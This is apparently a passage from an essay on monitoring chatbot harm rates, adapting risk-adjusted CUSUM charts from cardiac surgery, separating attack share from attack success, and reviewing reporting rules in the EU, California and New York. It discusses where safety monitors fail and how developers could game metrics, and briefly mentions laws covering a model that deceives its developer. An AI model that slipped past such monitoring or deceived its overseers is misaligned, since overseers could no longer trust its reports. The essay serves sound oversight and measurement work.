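The developer could also manipulate the expected risks. Steiner and colleagues note that the risk score used at the heart centre left out lung disease and how difficult a patient's arteries made the operation. Surgeons had to judge these themselves, and one who exaggerated them could always appear to do better than predicted. Staff who decide which attacks count as sophisticated could likewise exaggerate the sophistication and make a model look better than predicted, perhaps without meaning to.

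A real improvement can also make the chart less sensitive. If new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5% and the developer leaves the expected risk at 2%, the rate could climb back to 2% without triggering an alarm. Steiner and colleagues therefore run a second chart to detect improvements, and re-estimate the expected risks when it signals one.

### False alarms when the mix changes

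Even with correct expected risks, a change in case mix affects how often the chart gives false alarms. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) calculated this for more than 100,000 possible mixes of heart patients. The chart gave a false alarm every 7,500 patients with the original mix, but every 4,342 with a high-risk mix. For the chart designed to detect improvement, the interval fell to 3,983, so false alarms were almost twice as frequent.

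This happens because the outcomes of risky cases move the score more. The hospital's actual mix changed little from year to year, and the interval for the first chart would have stayed between about 6,700 and 8,000. Attack traffic can change much faster. By a rough calculation, raising the attack share from 1% to 3% would more than double the false alarms on a chart of all prompts. So the developer would be most likely to wrongly blame the model during a surge of attacks.

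Wittenberg also simulated a surgeon whose patients' odds of death doubled at the 201st patient. With the usual mix of patients, the chart signalled at patient 342. When the patients also became lower-risk at that point, it didn't signal. In another simulation, it signalled after the patients became higher-risk, although the surgeon's performance hadn't changed.

One solution is to keep recalculating the control limit for the cases that arrive, so that the false-alarm rate stays constant. Another is to chart the mix of cases and the performance together. Recalculating the limit wouldn't help with crude attacks, because the expected risks are wrong for those attacks. Charting the mix would at least show that the attacks had changed.

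### Monitoring with few human labels

All these charts need someone to judge whether each reply was harmful. If people can grade only 100 attacks a day, a CUSUM with a limit of 4.5 would take about six days to detect a doubling of attack success.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from another model. Suppose the model labels 5% of a large batch of replies as harmful. On a small sample that people also check, the model labels 6% as harmful and people label 4%. The model seems to overcount by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 3%. The method raises an alarm when the average rate since monitoring began is above a tolerated level by more than chance would explain. Its limit on false alarms holds however bad the model's labels are, but bad labels make it slower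 to raise an alarm.

In a test on a question-answering model, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 supplying the extra labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The gain is modest, but the method takes little extra work if another model already grades the traffic.

Zhang and colleagues raised the tested model's error rate by giving it harder questions, without changing the model. The alarm correctly detected a rise in total errors, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model had become worse. To monitor robustness, a developer would have to apply the method to attacks alone, preferably separately for each broad type of attack. This would also make better use of human labeling, since a random sample of 1,000 replies from all traffic will usually contain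 no harmful output if the harm rate is 30 per 100,000.

The method can also be slow to detect a rise after a long quiet period, because it averages over the whole time since monitoring began. After 12 months at 30 per 100,000, one month at 100 raises the average only to about 35. A developer should probably restart the average with each release.

Other monitors flag individual conversations as they happen. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold for a safety classifier so that it wrongly flags only a chosen share of safe conversations. The guarantee assumes that the data used to set the threshold resemble live traffic, which may no longer be true when attackers change methods. In their test on human attacks against a chatbot, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. Such a monitor can stop some harm as it occurs,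 but the number of alarms does not measure the harm rate.

### Three charts side by side

A developer can avoid many of these problems by plotting unadjusted total harm, the attack success rate and the attack share separately. Total harm should be estimated from a random sample of all replies, so that it doesn't depend on the attack detector. The attack share should come from a detector that reads only prompts, and the same judge should grade replies throughout. The developer can run a CUSUM on total harm and another on the attack success rate to detect changes too large to be chance.

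| Total harm | Attack success | Attack share | Likely reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Up | More attacks, or a loss of robustness that crude attacks hide | Limit the attackers' access, and check success by attack type |
| Up | Up | Flat | Weaker model or better attacks | Run saved attacks and the old model, then fix or roll back |
| Up | Up | Up | Both, and the weakness may be attracting attackers | Contain the harm first, then investigate |
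| Flat | Up | Down | Loss of robustness that a fall in attacks hides | Fix it before the attackers return |
| Flat | Down | Up | Better robustness, or a flood of crude attacks | Check success by attack type before crediting the model |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Harm to ordinary users, or attacks that the detector misses | Read the harmful conversations classed as ordinary |
| Down | Flat | Down | Fewer attackers | Keep the safeguards as they are |

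The fourth pattern is the easiest to miss. Suppose the attack share falls from 3% to 1% while attack success rises from 2% to 6%. Attacks cause 60 harmful outputs per 100,000 prompts in both periods, so total harm barely changes, from 69.7 to 69.9 per 100,000. If the attack share then returned to 3%, total harm would jump to 189.7. A team that tracked only total harm would not notice the problem until then.

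A rise in total harm needs a response whatever its cause, because the harm is real even if the model is no weaker. The other two charts help the developer choose the response. The developer might need to ban a thousand scripted accounts or repair a model that has started answering dangerous questions, and neither fix would solve the other problem.

The readings in the table are starting points for an investigation. Steiner and colleagues wanted an independent assessor with clinical knowledge to review the deaths that led to every signal, since the risk model might have missed something about the patients or someone other than the surgeon might have been at fault. For a chatbot, someone outside the team that built the model could read the harmful conversations that led to the alarm. A decomposition can then estimate how much each change contributed.

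The developer should also show the number of harmful outputs next to the rate. If use of the product doubles, all three charts can stay flat while it produces twice as many harmful outputs.

### When to reopen a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For a chatbot, it may depend on assumptions about how many attacks will arrive and how many will succeed. Suppose a safety case assumes an attack share of at most 2%, an attack success rate of at most 3% and the usual 0.01% harm rate on ordinary prompts. Total harm would be at most 69.8 per 100,000 prompts, which is within the developer's limit of 70.

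If the attack share rises to 3% and attack success is 2%, total harm is 69.7. That is still under the limit, and the observed-to-expected ratio may be exactly 1, but the assumption about attacks is wrong. If attack success also rose to 3%, which the safety case allows, total harm would be 99.7.

In the fourth pattern, total harm is also under the limit, at 69.9, but attack success is 6%. If the attack share rose to the permitted 2%, total harm would be about 130. Both situations are reasons to reopen the safety case, even though the system hasn't yet exceeded its limit. A rise in harm to ordinary users above the assumed rate is another.

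A fall in the attack share doesn't invalidate the argument, but it is a poor reason to remove safeguards, because the attackers may come back. If the share rises but stays within the assumed range, the developer needn't revisit the argument but should still deal with the extra attacks.

For the most severe harms, the safety case should use the absolute number of attempts. If 100 people a year try to get help with a mass-casualty weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. With 1,000 people, it is 1 a year. Yet the attack share might not change if ordinary use also grew tenfold.

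### What to publish

Three reporting policies would give readers quite different accounts of the earlier example, in which both the attack share and the attack success rate rose from April to May.

| Policy | Published result for May |
|---|---|
| Adjusted only | 43% more harm than expected |
| Unadjusted only | Harm up from 29.9 to 99.7 per 100,000 |
| Both, with strata | Both results, plus attack share up from 1% to 3%, attack success up from 2% to 3%, and ordinary harm unchanged at 10 per 100,000 |

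The strongest argument for publishing only adjusted rates is that they make comparisons between developers fairer. Unadjusted rates would make a well-known chatbot look worse than an equally robust rival that gets fewer attacks, and would give the well-known chatbot's developer a reason to avoid risky but useful markets. Publishing a single adjusted figure also stops the developer from choosing whichever result looks better each month. But readers would have to trust the developer's attack labels and baseline, and they wouldn't learn that total harm had more than tripled.

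Unadjusted rates show what happened without anyone having to decide which prompts were attacks or why they were sent. They also credit the developer for keeping attackers out, which an adjusted rate may not do. These are strong reasons to use them when the public wants to know how much harm a product causes. Their weakness is that they fall when ordinary use grows, and a decline in attacks can hide a loss of robustness.

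Publishing both the raw and adjusted rates, broken down by stratum, lets readers check the adjustment and apply a different one if they disagree. It also suits readers with different aims, since some may want to judge the model and others the developer. The main objection is that attackers will learn which methods to use if a developer publishes success rates for each one. The developer could instead publish rates for broad categories after a delay and give the details to auditors in confidence.

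This third policy seems best for most developers, with the unadjusted rate as the headline figure because it is harder to manipulate. The developer should commit to the categories and the baseline before seeing the results. Comparing only services with similar attack shares, as hospitals are compared within peer groups, could supplement these figures, but it would hide any harm common to the whole group.

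### Why aviation counts attacks separately

Aviation statistics commonly count deliberate acts separately from accidents. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, and a Russian airliner broke up over Egypt after a suspected bombing. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported 136 deaths from accidents that year, excluding the 374 people killed in these two crashes.

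Leaving attacks out of the accident rate makes sense if the rate is meant to show whether aircraft, maintenance and training are getting safer. A bombing provides little evidence about any of them, and a few attacks could hide years of engineering progress. Security agencies also deal with attacks, so someone is still responsible for them.

The split works much less well for a chatbot's harm rate, because many of the chatbot's safeguards exist to stop deliberate misuse. Airport security is a closer comparison than aircraft engineering, and a figure that left out every bomb that got through would be a poor measure of airport security. In the April and May example, a report that counted only accidents would show about 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 in both months.

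Investigators can usually establish whether a plane crash was deliberate, but an AI developer often has to guess a user's intent from a few lines of text. If attacks didn't count toward its harm rate, the developer could lower the rate by classifying more of its failures as attacks. Even in aviation, a deliberate act can reveal a problem with a safeguard. The Germanwings co-pilot kept the captain out with a reinforced cockpit door, which airlines had installed to stop hijackers.

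Developers can learn from separate harm rates for adversarial and non-adversarial prompts, because stopping attackers and preventing accidental harm require different work. They should report both rates and count both kinds of harm in the total.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates for these reports. Providers report how many restrictions they impose on their own initiative, including account suspensions and terminations. They also report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated moderation system.

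These are mostly counts of what the provider did, so they have the same problem as Anthropic's ban totals. The section on a provider's own moderation has no column for total traffic and no instruction to adjust the counts, though a provider could mention a surge of attacks in the optional context columns. Providers may also publish corrected versions of old reports after changing their method, which would let them recalculate earlier figures with a new detector.

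The templates fit chatbots awkwardly. When Anthropic reported on Claude.ai for May to December 2025, it included only the parts that the Act covers and noted that the format was not always suitable for such a service.

California's SB 53 focuses on severe incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The state must publish anonymised totals every year, and the first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks, but the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures it requires, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

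New York's RAISE Act will take effect on the same day. Amendments this year brought it closer to the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's own annual reports begin in 2028.

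A chatbot's rate of hateful replies could triple without meeting New York's definition of a critical incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a single event in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

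None of these reporting duties requires an attack share, an attack success rate or a harm rate adjusted for either. The state totals also won't include a measure of usage, so a rise could just mean that more people are using AI. However, New York requires large developers to describe how they revisit their safety frameworks, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer could use that description to commit publicly to a review whenever attacks exceed the level assumed in its safety case.

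The RAISE Act also does not stop large developers from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for an alleged harm. A developer might, for example, blame a surge in attackers. Records of the attack share and attack success rate from before the incident would help a court or regulator judge whether the attackers had changed or the system had become easier to attack.
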